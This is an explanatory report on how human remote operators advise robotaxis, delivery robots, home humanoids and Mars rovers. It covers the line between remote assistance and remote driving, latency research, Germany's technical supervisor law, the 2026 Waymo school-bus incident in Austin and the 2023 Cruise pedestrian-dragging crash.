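Companies also limit which requests each operator can answer. Waymo trains and tests agents separately for each type of request, and each agent's account opens only the tools the agent is certified to use. Agents cannot change these permissions themselves. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certificate immediately and must complete remedial training to regain it. All agents recertify every six months.

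Waymo's most complex tasks go to its Event Response Team, whose members are its most senior agents and all work in the United States. An ordinary agent who encounters a collision or a police officer at the window passes the case to that team. This escalation from one person to another takes time because the new person has to understand the scene from the beginning. Motional also has supervisors on site with its agents for escalation and oversight.

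Certifying agents by task has a weakness because the software chooses an agent based on its own classification of the problem, which may be wrong. A car that misclassifies a crash scene as ordinary congestion would request a path and could reach an agent trained only to suggest paths. Agents therefore need a quick way to reclassify a request. In August 2026 the industry's safety consortium published guidance on training and assessing these agents in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026).

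### Can an adviser be a driver?

All seven companies insist that the software does the driving, although Tesla allows an exception as a last resort. They rely on SAE International's distinction between remote assistance, which is event-driven, and remote driving, which is real-time performance of "part or all" of the dynamic driving task (the moment-to-moment work of driving).

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group within SAE International, elaborated on this in *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). The document covers triggers, data and training, and treats assistance as guidance without direct control. It adds, in a sentence that Koopman quotes, that assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. In practice, the car has to ask for help, because nobody expects an assistant to notice a danger and intervene.

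At the time, Koopman told AutoVision News that the document was "useful and timely", and that frequent calls for help might be a problem for a company's costs but not for safety. By 2026 his view had changed. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he strongly disagrees with any reading of the guidance that gives assistants no role in safety.

Koopman objects that a driver has to recognise things as well as steer. SAE's own definition of the driving task includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, so if a car cannot tell whether a traffic light is red and asks a person, that person is doing part of the driving. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) suggests that an assistant in San Francisco was driving when they told a Waymo that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a vehicle crossing on green,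 though nobody was seriously hurt.

SAE's text does not settle whether telling a car the colour of a traffic light is assistance or driving. In its empty-bag example, the remote assistant also recognises the object for the car, so recognition alone cannot turn assistance into driving. The difference may be timing. A light can change within ten seconds, while a bag will still be a bag, so an answer about a light is much closer to real-time driving.

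The companies reply that the car performs the whole driving task throughout, treats the operator's answer as one input among many and can reject it. Waymo adds that it does not design help requests for avoiding collisions, which the car handles itself. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, answers that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He argues in his article on human roles that requesting help is pointless if the answer cannot change what the car does.

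The companies' reply is convincing when the car can check the agent's answer for itself. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist. The reply is much weaker when the car requests help because it cannot identify something. If the car is uncertain about a traffic light's colour, it can check an answer of "green" against little except the behaviour of other traffic. The ability to refuse advice therefore protects better against bad paths than against false information.

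In 2025 Koopman wrote that all remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably count as driving. He later suggested that a car might drop to SAE Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help. Level 2 fits this situation poorly because a Level 2 driver supervises continually. An assistant who answers one question does not supervise the car, which still brakes for hazards on its own.

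Koopman offers a better solution by dividing the work among six roles: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. The person in each role is responsible for that part of the work. The person who said the light was green was responsible for looking at it carefully, but not for spotting a pedestrian nobody had asked about. Koopman also warns against blaming operators for mistakes that a company's procedures made inevitable.

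Definitions also vary between countries. Britain's national standards body, BSI (2023), counts a person as a remote driver if they monitor the road from out of sight of the vehicle, ready to make an immediate safety-critical intervention. Someone whose only control is a stop button could therefore count as a remote driver. At the United Nations, a working group on automated driving failed to agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". The UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes a proposal to explain that the two terms were never meant to differ.

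Engineers can avoid some of this argument by asking whether the system would be safe without the person. If a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, guidance from DGITM (2024), the French government's transport directorate, requires developers to include that intervention in the system's safety demonstration, whatever the person's job title is.

### Germany's technical supervisor

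Germany has given the adviser legal duties without making the adviser a driver. A 2021 law created the role of technical supervisor (summarised in English by the Library of Congress, 2021), and the rules are now in the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909). The supervisor must be a natural person, who can switch off a vehicle's autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes.

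Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a broken-down lorry and can pass only by crossing a solid centre line, which traffic law forbids. The Act sets out the following course:

1. The shuttle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, stopping in the safest place it can with its hazard lights on.
2. It proposes possible manoeuvres, such as crossing the line, and sends the supervisor data for judging them.
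3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. They must release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic safety.
4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

This is the legal equivalent of Motional's plan approval, with two added requirements. The data must allow the supervisor to make a judgement, so a supervisor whose video has frozen has no basis for a release. The supervisor must also act when the conditions are met, and so may not leave the shuttle behind the lorry just to be safe.

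For other problems the vehicle cannot handle alone, the Act lets the supervisor specify a manoeuvre, which is closer to suggesting a path. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and return to a minimal risk condition. Germany requires this ability to refuse as a condition of approval, while American companies describe it as a feature of their designs.

The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. Slides in the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describe the role as "not a substitute for the driver", so the vehicle must be able to alert the supervisor when it needs a decision. The Act requires the alert to come with "sufficient" time in reserve, but does not specify how many seconds. Whenever a vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must immediately contact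 the people on board.

The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation that implements the Act, requires the keeper of such a vehicle, usually its owner, to prove that a supervisor can release manoeuvres at all times in the proposed operating area. A gap in mobile coverage could therefore keep a street out of that area. The keeper must also store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the commands sent from outside, and connection details such as latency. People with claims after a crash can demand the data they need. In the United States, a claimant who wants to know what an operator told a car may have to get the records from a company that regards them as trade secrets.

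German law deals with remote driving separately. Since 1 December 2025, a regulation has allowed trials on public roads for five years, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. The regulation treats the person steering from outside as the vehicle's driver. Germany thus gives clear legal effect to a boundary that Americans argue over, between a supervisor who releases a manoeuvre for the vehicle to perform and a remote driver who performs the manoeuvre.

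### Pavements, offices and homes

Direct control is less dangerous at low speed, so operators of slower robots tend to have more of it. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* is a standard for low-speed vehicles that carry passengers or goods on fixed routes. It covers remote monitoring, remote assistance and remote driving "under very limited conditions". Remote driving is common enough on pavements that He and colleagues could train a controller on 300 hours of it. Steering a robot round a bin at walking pace is often quicker than explaining the route. Serve's supervisors also monitor their robots, so they can step in without a request, whereas Waymo's agents do not step in without one.

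Other robots ask whoever is nearby for help. Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon built the CoBots, wheeled robots that escorted visitors and carried things around office buildings from about 2010. A CoBot had no arms, so it asked people to press lift buttons or open doors. When it lost track of its position, a visitor could help by reading a door label. In return, the robot guided the visitor, who was less familiar with the building. The researchers called this symbiotic autonomy.

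Unlike a remote operator, a bystander can see the whole corridor without a camera, doesn't depend on a radio link to the robot, and can press the lift button in person. But bystanders have no training, may be in a hurry and have no duty to help. There may be nobody there, so the group also worked on how a robot could plan where to look for help, such as in an occupied office, instead of waiting by the lift.

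A robot should therefore ask a bystander only for small, harmless things whose results it can check. For example, it can ask someone to press a lift button and then see whether the doors open. A delivery robot could reasonably ask a passer-by to move a bicycle off the pavement, but it should not ask whether the road is clear, because it cannot check whether that person is paying attention or is a child playing a joke.

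Operators of home humanoids can take direct control routinely, whereas for Tesla's cars this is a last resort. When the robot maker 1X opened orders for its Neo humanoid in October 2025, it offered owners the option of booking a company employee to operate the robot remotely for chores it could not yet do. A yes or no is not enough to teach a robot how to load an unfamiliar dishwasher. Direct control is also less risky in a home, where a mistake might break a plate, than in traffic, where it could cause a collision.

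The main risk in a home is to privacy, because the operator can see the family while helping the robot. 1X said that owners would have to approve a session, and could blur people in the video and mark areas as off limits. These controls would be in addition to any checks by the robot's software. Unlike a robotaxi, a home robot needs its owner's approval to get help, and the owner may be asleep or at work when the robot gets stuck.

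## Delay and mistakes in operators' answers

An operator's answer can be wrong or arrive too late to use. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between robot and operator. Response time is the time from a help request to a usable answer, so it also includes the wait for an operator and the time the operator takes to decide. For robotaxis, latency is a fraction of a second and response time is usually several seconds, so a company can shorten one without much affecting the other.

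### Latency figures from 2026

When Senator Markey asked seven companies about latency, his letter defined it as the time from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, which is really part of the response time. The companies that gave figures mostly gave signal travel times instead. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way latencies:

| Company | Typical | Worst case |
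|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional, car to operator | 300 ms | Not published |
| Motional, operator to car | 80 ms | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. The other companies' figures are only roughly comparable, because Waymo reported medians and May Mobility reported a usual range. Motional's figures differ by direction, probably because video from the vehicle takes longer to encode and send than an operator's short reply.

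Waymo argues that physical distance matters much less than network distance, because its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency. Markey's office replies that Waymo's own latency figure for the Philippines undermines this. Both have a point, because light in optical fibre takes about 5 ms to travel 1,000 km, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 ms but crossing the Pacific adds at least 60 ms. Distance therefore probably explains more than half of the extra 100 ms for the Philippines.

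That extra time hardly affects advice. Waymo says in its letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". If it were five seconds, moving an agent from the Philippines to Arizona would save 0.2 seconds on the round trip, or 4% of the total. Resolving an incident can take much longer than getting a single answer. After a shooting in Austin in 2026, an ambulance had to seek another route because of a Waymo car. Waymo said the episode lasted just under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

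Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Timing responses reduces waiting, but it can also encourage agents to answer before they have looked properly at the situation.

### Remote driving under delay

Latency matters most when a person steers. Suppose an operator is driving a vehicle remotely at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a round-trip latency of 0.5 seconds, and a child steps into the road. The image takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator, the operator takes one second to react, and the brake command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the vehicle. In those 1.5 seconds, the vehicle travels 15 metres before it starts to brake. With a driver on board who reacts equally fast, it would travel 10 metres. Braking at 5 m/s² adds another 10 metres in both cases.

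The distance is shorter at lower speeds. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the vehicle would travel 6.7 metres before braking, and a delivery robot at walking pace would travel about two metres.

Delay also makes steering unstable. An operator who sees the vehicle drifting left steers right, sees no change for half a second and steers further right. By the time the first correction appears on the screen, the vehicle has turned too far and the operator has to correct the other way. These swings can grow at higher speeds or longer delays.

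In 2019 Stefan Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive remotely in a simulator and found that their driving was already worse at a latency of about 300 ms. Markey's office cites this experiment to warn that 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Delay also affects people driving slower robots. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), ten people drove a mobile robot along a simulated route at six delays from 0 to 500 ms, trying to finish quickly and accurately. Their performance fell significantly at 200 to 300 ms.

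People can adapt to delay by slowing down, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the delay. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) avoids this problem by using an automatic controller to keep a simulated car in its lane. The researchers ran it 30 times at each of six latency levels. Control worsened out of proportion to the delay, and it became even less stable when they delayed the steering commands as well as the video. Because the controller steered in a fixed way, the results don't predict how well a cautious person would cope.

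Software on the vehicle can compensate for some of the delay. *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026) describes a small vehicle with a neural network that helps the operator keep to the lane. In three trials without steering assistance, at 1.2 m/s on a banked road with 500 ms of latency, the operator put a wheel an average of 15 cm over the lane border. Deviations were much smaller with assistance.

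Even over a fast network, a vehicle can be slow to respond to an operator's commands. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a trial in which the delay between a steering command and the vehicle's response reached 750 ms, much of it from the vehicle's steering system. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h. They analysed steering over about 250 seconds of driving, so this limit is more a cautious judgement than a measured threshold.

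The evidence on varying delays is mixed. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which operators tolerated small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. This is plausible because an operator can learn to steer early to allow for a constant delay. But Neumeier and colleagues did not consistently find that variable latency made driving worse.

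With longer delays, people stop steering continuously. In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had people control a remote manipulator with delays of about one to three seconds. The operators made a small movement and waited to see the result before making the next. This strategy is stable but slow, and it works only if the machine can safely stand still between movements.

### Why advice tolerates more delay

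When an operator gives advice, the robot still runs the fast control loop. If an operator marks a path round a skip, the robot uses its own sensors to stay on that path and brakes for pedestrians itself. A quarter-second delay postpones the start of the manoeuvre but does not make the steering unstable.

Some methods reduce the effects of latency even though the operator does more than advise the vehicle. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) describes one that minimizes these effects by having the operator draw a trajectory for the vehicle to follow. The paper still classes this as remote driving, because the operator determines the vehicle's movement.

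An interface that avoids the latency problem can make operators take longer to respond. In *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024), people controlled a miniature vehicle either with a steering wheel or by entering the path and speed separately. They preferred separate entry but took longer with it. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares three ways of helping automated cars past roadworks: planning a path, guiding the trajectory and setting waypoints. Its 23 participants preferred path planning and resolved the fewest requests with trajectory guidance. The interface could therefore affect a passenger's wait more than the operator's location does.

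Some operators' answers, such as one about a gap in traffic, stay true for only a few seconds. Markey's office notes that neither research nor federal standards have identified a latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. A single limit would probably be of little use, and it would make more sense to give each kind of question its own maximum response time, after which the robot discards the answer and looks again.

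### Driving on Mars

Latency alone rules out remote driving on Mars. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, depending on the positions of the planets, and took about 20 minutes in early December 2025. At that delay, NASA's Perseverance rover, which has a top speed of about 4 cm/s, could travel roughly 100 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving a command to stop, even if the operator answered instantly.

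The operators therefore usually send a plan for a day or more at a time. Towards the end of a Martian day, the rover sends pictures and information about its condition to Earth through orbiting spacecraft. Engineers work out exactly where the rover is, agree the next targets with scientists, write the commands and simulate the riskier ones. They transmit the plan in the Martian morning, and the rover carries it out alone. If the rover stops with a problem at midday, it may wait until the next morning for new instructions. At most 45 minutes of that wait is latency, so even on Mars the response time depends mainly on how people organise their work.

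Perseverance can steer itself between waypoints with software called AutoNav. The software builds a three-dimensional map of the ground ahead from pairs of camera images. It checks many short paths for rocks, steep slopes and places where the rover's underside might touch the ground, then chooses a safe one that leads towards the waypoint. It does this while the rover is moving, whereas earlier rovers had to keep stopping to compute. The rover also compares successive images to check for wheel slip.

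During Perseverance's first Martian year, AutoNav evaluated the ground for 88% of the 17.7 km the rover drove. In 14 years, the older rover Opportunity drove only 2.4 km with its own hazard checks. The 88% measures distance instead of time, and people still chose the destinations, so it is not an autonomy ratio.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes planned with generative AI. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory gave Anthropic's Claude orbital images and slope data. The model identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a series of waypoints to avoid them. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers tested them on a digital copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

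The AI model did part of the operators' planning but did not steer the rover. Daily planning leaves hours to check a plan before the rover acts on it. A robotaxi company that wants an answer within seconds has to rely much more on the judgement of the first person who answers.

### Joining in the middle

An operator needs situation awareness to answer well. Mica Endsley divides this into perception, understanding and prediction. An operator helping a delivery robot at a skip might notice a cyclist, understand that the cyclist wants the same gap as the robot, and predict that both will reach it in three seconds.

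An operator who joins midway hasn't seen what just happened. If a cyclist passed behind a parked van five seconds earlier, the operator may think the road is empty. They also don't know whether the van has just stopped or has been there all morning. A driver who has been watching the road has already worked much of this out.

Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured how long people need to take in a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, lasting from 1 to 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged their relative speeds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their judgement of speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. An operator who answers within a few seconds is therefore probably better at judging whether a lane is blocked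 than whether there is time to pull out.

People also vary widely in how long they take to resume driving. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took back control of an automated car at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and longer on average if they had been reading. These drivers were already sitting in the simulated car, while a remote operator may be looking at an unfamiliar street in another city. A system that allows for only the average takeover time will leave many operators unprepared.

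An operator watching through a camera gets less information than one at the scene. In a study of search-and-rescue robots, Holly Yanco and Jill Drury found that operators spent about 30% of their time working out where the robot was and what surrounded it, and still had trouble avoiding collisions. Drury, Yanco and Brenden Keyes later had eight rescue specialists use two interfaces, one built around video and the other around a three-dimensional map. The specialists understood the robot's location and condition better with the map, and its surroundings and activities better with the video. This suggests that an operator needs both views, though the result may not transfer fully to road vehicles because the eight specialized in rescue, not driving.

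A replay of the seconds before the robot stopped would show the operator some of the missing history. Watching it would also add those seconds to the response time, so a replay is most useful when the robot can safely wait.

### Trust in the robot's suggestion

An operator who lacks information may rely on the robot's own interpretation. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this tendency with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

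People can overtrust a robot even after seeing it make mistakes. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although half had just seen it navigate badly. They were visitors in an apparent emergency, so trained operators might be more sceptical.

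These experiments suggest that when a help request shows the robot's preferred plan, the operator's approval is not a fully independent check on that plan. For a high-risk question, the screen could show the scene first and reveal the robot's suggestion only after the operator has answered.

### The Austin school bus

On 12 January 2026, an operator's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

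At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction in the left eastbound through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistants the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none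 crashed.

Latency is a poor explanation for this mistake. The Waymo was stationary and the stop arms were still extended after the answer arrived, so "No" was wrong even if the agent's picture was half a second old. Markey's office asked whether the picture was outdated and whether the agent held a US driving licence. The agent probably did, because they were in Michigan and only Waymo's overseas staff may qualify with a local licence instead.

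The NTSB has not published what the agent saw or how long they looked. A poor-quality image might have shown the lights between flashes, but that would not hide two stop arms. The question's wording may have contributed to the mistake, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. The passing cars could also have made "No" seem plausible.

Waymo had already changed how its software handled school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars had stopped for a school bus, then moved off because the software misclassified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The fault appeared after a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to it. By 17 November 2025, the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped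 for the bus took priority over moving out of the way.

In the January case, by contrast, the car stopped and, still uncertain, sent a question to an operator, whose answer gave it a reason to go. An update that corrects how the car ranks its priorities cannot by itself prevent this, because the operator's answer removes the reason to stay stopped.

### Can the robot reject a wrong answer?

Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". But when a car relies on an operator to identify something, as with the red light in San Francisco, it can do little to check the answer.

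Traffic has to stop for school buses partly because a child may step out from behind one, where neither a driver nor a sensor can detect the child in time. Waymo states in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, but that ability is no substitute for obeying the bus's stop signal.

The car's own data might still have given reason to doubt the agent's "No". The car had stopped by itself and sent a question specifically about a school bus, so its software had presumably estimated that one was likely. A robot can combine such an estimate with the operator's answer instead of relying on the answer alone.

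Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car stops 1,000 times because it is 70% sure that it sees a school bus with active signals, and that operators answer wrongly 2% of the time. Operators wrongly answer "No" in 14 of the 700 real cases and correctly answer "No" in 294 of the other 300. So 14 of the 308 "No" answers, or 4.5%, are wrong.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of when to ask for help, that illegally passing a bus has a cost of 1,000 and asking another operator has a cost of 5. Moving off after one "No" then has an expected cost of about 45, so the car should ask again. A second "No" would lower the chance of an active bus to about 0.1% and the expected cost to about 1, so the car could then proceed.

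The car's initial confidence makes a large difference. If it initially put the probability of active signals at 99%, one "No" would lower that probability only to about 67%. The car should then stay where it is unless it gets much stronger evidence.

This calculation depends on the car producing a reliable confidence estimate, which learned models often fail to do. It also assumes that operators make independent mistakes. Two people looking at the same blurred picture could easily make the same mistake, so the second should get a different camera view or a short replay. Other traffic is not a dependable check either. In Austin, four human drivers had wrongly passed the bus before the agent answered.

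A simpler safeguard is to check a "No" more strictly than a "Yes", because a wrong "No" may endanger a child, while a wrong "Yes" keeps the car waiting. Waymo could require two agents to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, or keep the car stopped until it detects that the stop arms are in. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests using online bus-tracking software to avoid school buses. The tracking data could also help a car check an operator's answer, because it would not depend on the car's cameras.

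### What investigators have found since

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It has extended the investigation to a similar incident on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Regulators and companies are not required to follow the NTSB's recommendations.

In November 2026 the road safety regulator NHTSA, which can require a recall, returned to the subject and opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is trying to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA found that most of the school-bus incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix. It has kept the total number of incidents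 confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and it has not concluded that the fix failed.

Waymo responded that its cars had improved significantly around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Neither agency has published how many of the later incidents involved a remote assistant's answer, so it is unclear whether the January incident was an isolated human error or part of a pattern.

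## What the robot does when no usable answer comes

A robot that asks for help may get no usable answer because every operator is busy, the radio link fails, or the reply arrives after the situation has changed. It then needs a fallback that it can carry out without an operator. Aurora makes this a safety requirement for its driverless lorries. Interiano writes that if nobody responds, for whatever reason, the lorry's safety should not suffer, and it would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

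### From carrying on to waiting for recovery

The robot tries its fallbacks in order, starting with the one that preserves the most of its task. If it cannot carry out a fallback safely, it moves to the next.

| Fallback | Perception it needs | Power and working parts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with reduced ambition, such as a lower speed or simpler route | Almost as much as normal work, but over a shorter distance at lower speed | Enough charge to finish, plus a reserve |
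| Retreat to known ground or restored contact | Its position on a recorded route, and any new obstacles there | Enough charge for the way back |
| Pull over | Free space at the side, approaching traffic, and anything touching or under the robot | Drive, steering and brakes for up to a minute or so |
| Stop in place | Very little | Brakes and warning lights |
| Wait for physical recovery | Enough to notice people nearby before it moves again | Charge for the radio and lights |

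The upper steps need the most perception, but robots often need a fallback because their perception is failing. Before the robot begins a step, its software should therefore check that the sensors and estimates needed for that step still work.

Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, similarly ranked its cars' faults in five "degraded states". In the first, for minor faults, a car finished its shift. In the second, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, a backup system slowed it gradually while steering it out of places such as junctions, and in the fifth, it braked quickly in its lane. Staff had to fetch the car in the last three states.

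Those states cover faults in the car, but an unanswered help request also needs a time limit, because the robot may be working properly. The delivery robot at the skip could wait two minutes for an operator and then take the longer route along the opposite pavement. If it cannot cross the road, it could go back to a wide stretch of pavement and wait there, clear of the dropped kerb.

### Cars, legged robots, drones and underground explorers

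Stopping is easiest for a wheeled robot on a pavement, where it needs almost no power and other traffic moves at walking pace. For a car, the risk of stopping depends on the road. At 65 mph, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s², needs about 104 metres to stop. A robotaxi that halts just beyond a bend may leave that driver less distance.

A legged robot uses its motors to stand, so it has to lower itself before it cuts their power. It can sit down on level ground, but on a staircase it could slide or fall, so it should normally reach a landing first.

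A drone cannot stop and wait for long, because hovering uses roughly as much power as flying and leaves it only minutes to do something else. Many drones that lose their control signal climb to a preset height, fly back to the recorded take-off point and land. Climbing helps them avoid trees and buildings, but a drone under a bridge could hit it.

A robot exploring underground routinely loses radio contact because rock blocks the signal. It would explore very little if it stopped each time, so designers often let it continue alone and return to radio range with its map, as teams have done in underground contests. Stopping deep in a tunnel is a poor choice because the robot may block the way for others and its operators may not know where it is.

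Any robot that plans to retreat must turn round in time. Suppose it sets out fully charged, keeps a share r of its battery in reserve, and uses k times as much energy coming back as going out. It must turn back once it has used this share of its battery:

(1 − r)/(1 + k)

A drone that waits too long for an operator's answer may no longer have enough battery to fly home. If it keeps a 20% reserve and the return takes as much energy as the flight out, it can use at most 40% of its battery on the way out. If a headwind makes the return take 1.5 times as much energy, that limit falls to 32%.

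### What "minimal risk" means

SAE International defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition to which a person or the automated system may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The fallback is the manoeuvre that leads to this condition. SAE does not specify where the vehicle must stop. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, it may stop in its lane, move out of traffic or even return to its depot.

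Despite its name, a "minimal risk condition" need not be the one with the objectively lowest risk, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The definition also addresses only the risk of a crash, so a car can satisfy it while blocking an ambulance or leaving a passenger on a flyover.

Stopping can create risk, and so can moving to a better place to stop. A car with a failed sensor may be safer at the roadside than in its lane, but it has to get there using its remaining sensors. After a collision, the car may be unable to identify what it hit or locate that person or object.

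### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan crossed Market Street in San Francisco side by side. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against the signal had paused in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, a legal one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined their timelines, from which these events come:

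| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 s | Its left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car into a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
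| 8.8 s | It comes to rest, about 20 feet from its first stop |

The car pulled over because of two wrong inferences. The software worked out where the car had been hit from the position of the tracked object just before impact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its LiDAR could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal impact with a person, but because it registered a side impact, it looked for a stopping place in the outermost lane.

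The car was already in that lane. However, its map had the lane's edge mislabelled, so the software rejected the position and moved on.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed. The car carried out its fallback as designed, but it acted on false information. Its failure to classify the woman consistently as a pedestrian did not cause the second movement, because after a collision the software treated every non-vehicle object as a person. Better pedestrian recognition alone might therefore not have kept the car still. The car needed to locate her, or to stay still until it had. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

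The car stopped dragging the person because a check meant for something else detected that its wheels were turning at inconsistent speeds. The car never identified the person underneath. Without that check, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided contact only by sending its braking command at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, when the woman had just landed in its lane. The car sent the command 0.25 seconds beforehand, but Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman argues that the danger was apparent earlier, because the car was tracking a pedestrian stranded in front of moving traffic in the next lane. They agree about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have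 driven on without investigating.

### What Cruise's remote staff could do

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Nobody was watching the car before the crash. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, when the assistants connected, one saw the pedestrian on the bonnet in slightly delayed video, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over". Quinn Emanuel could not interview either person to verify this.

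The staff could not have prevented the movement, which began 0.05 seconds after the car stopped. Even an assistant who answered instantly would have needed several seconds to understand the scene. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move after such a collision until it knows where everyone nearby is, including anyone under it. He suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the lane quickly.

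A short wait seems clearly right for a car already next to the kerbside cycle lane on a city street with a 25 mph limit. It is harder to justify on a freeway, where another vehicle may hit the stationary car. The permitted wait should therefore depend on traffic speed and on how likely it is that the car has struck a person.

The remote staff could still have called for an ambulance. A bystander alerted emergency dispatchers two minutes after the crash, and Koopman finds no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Rescuers arrived about six minutes after that and used the car's voice link to ask the remote staff to keep it still, which was probably the most useful thing the staff did.

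Escalation inside the company also failed. Remote staff had labelled the event a minor collision, and Cruise did not raise it to the highest severity level until two hours later. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., after examining data from the remote assistance centre.

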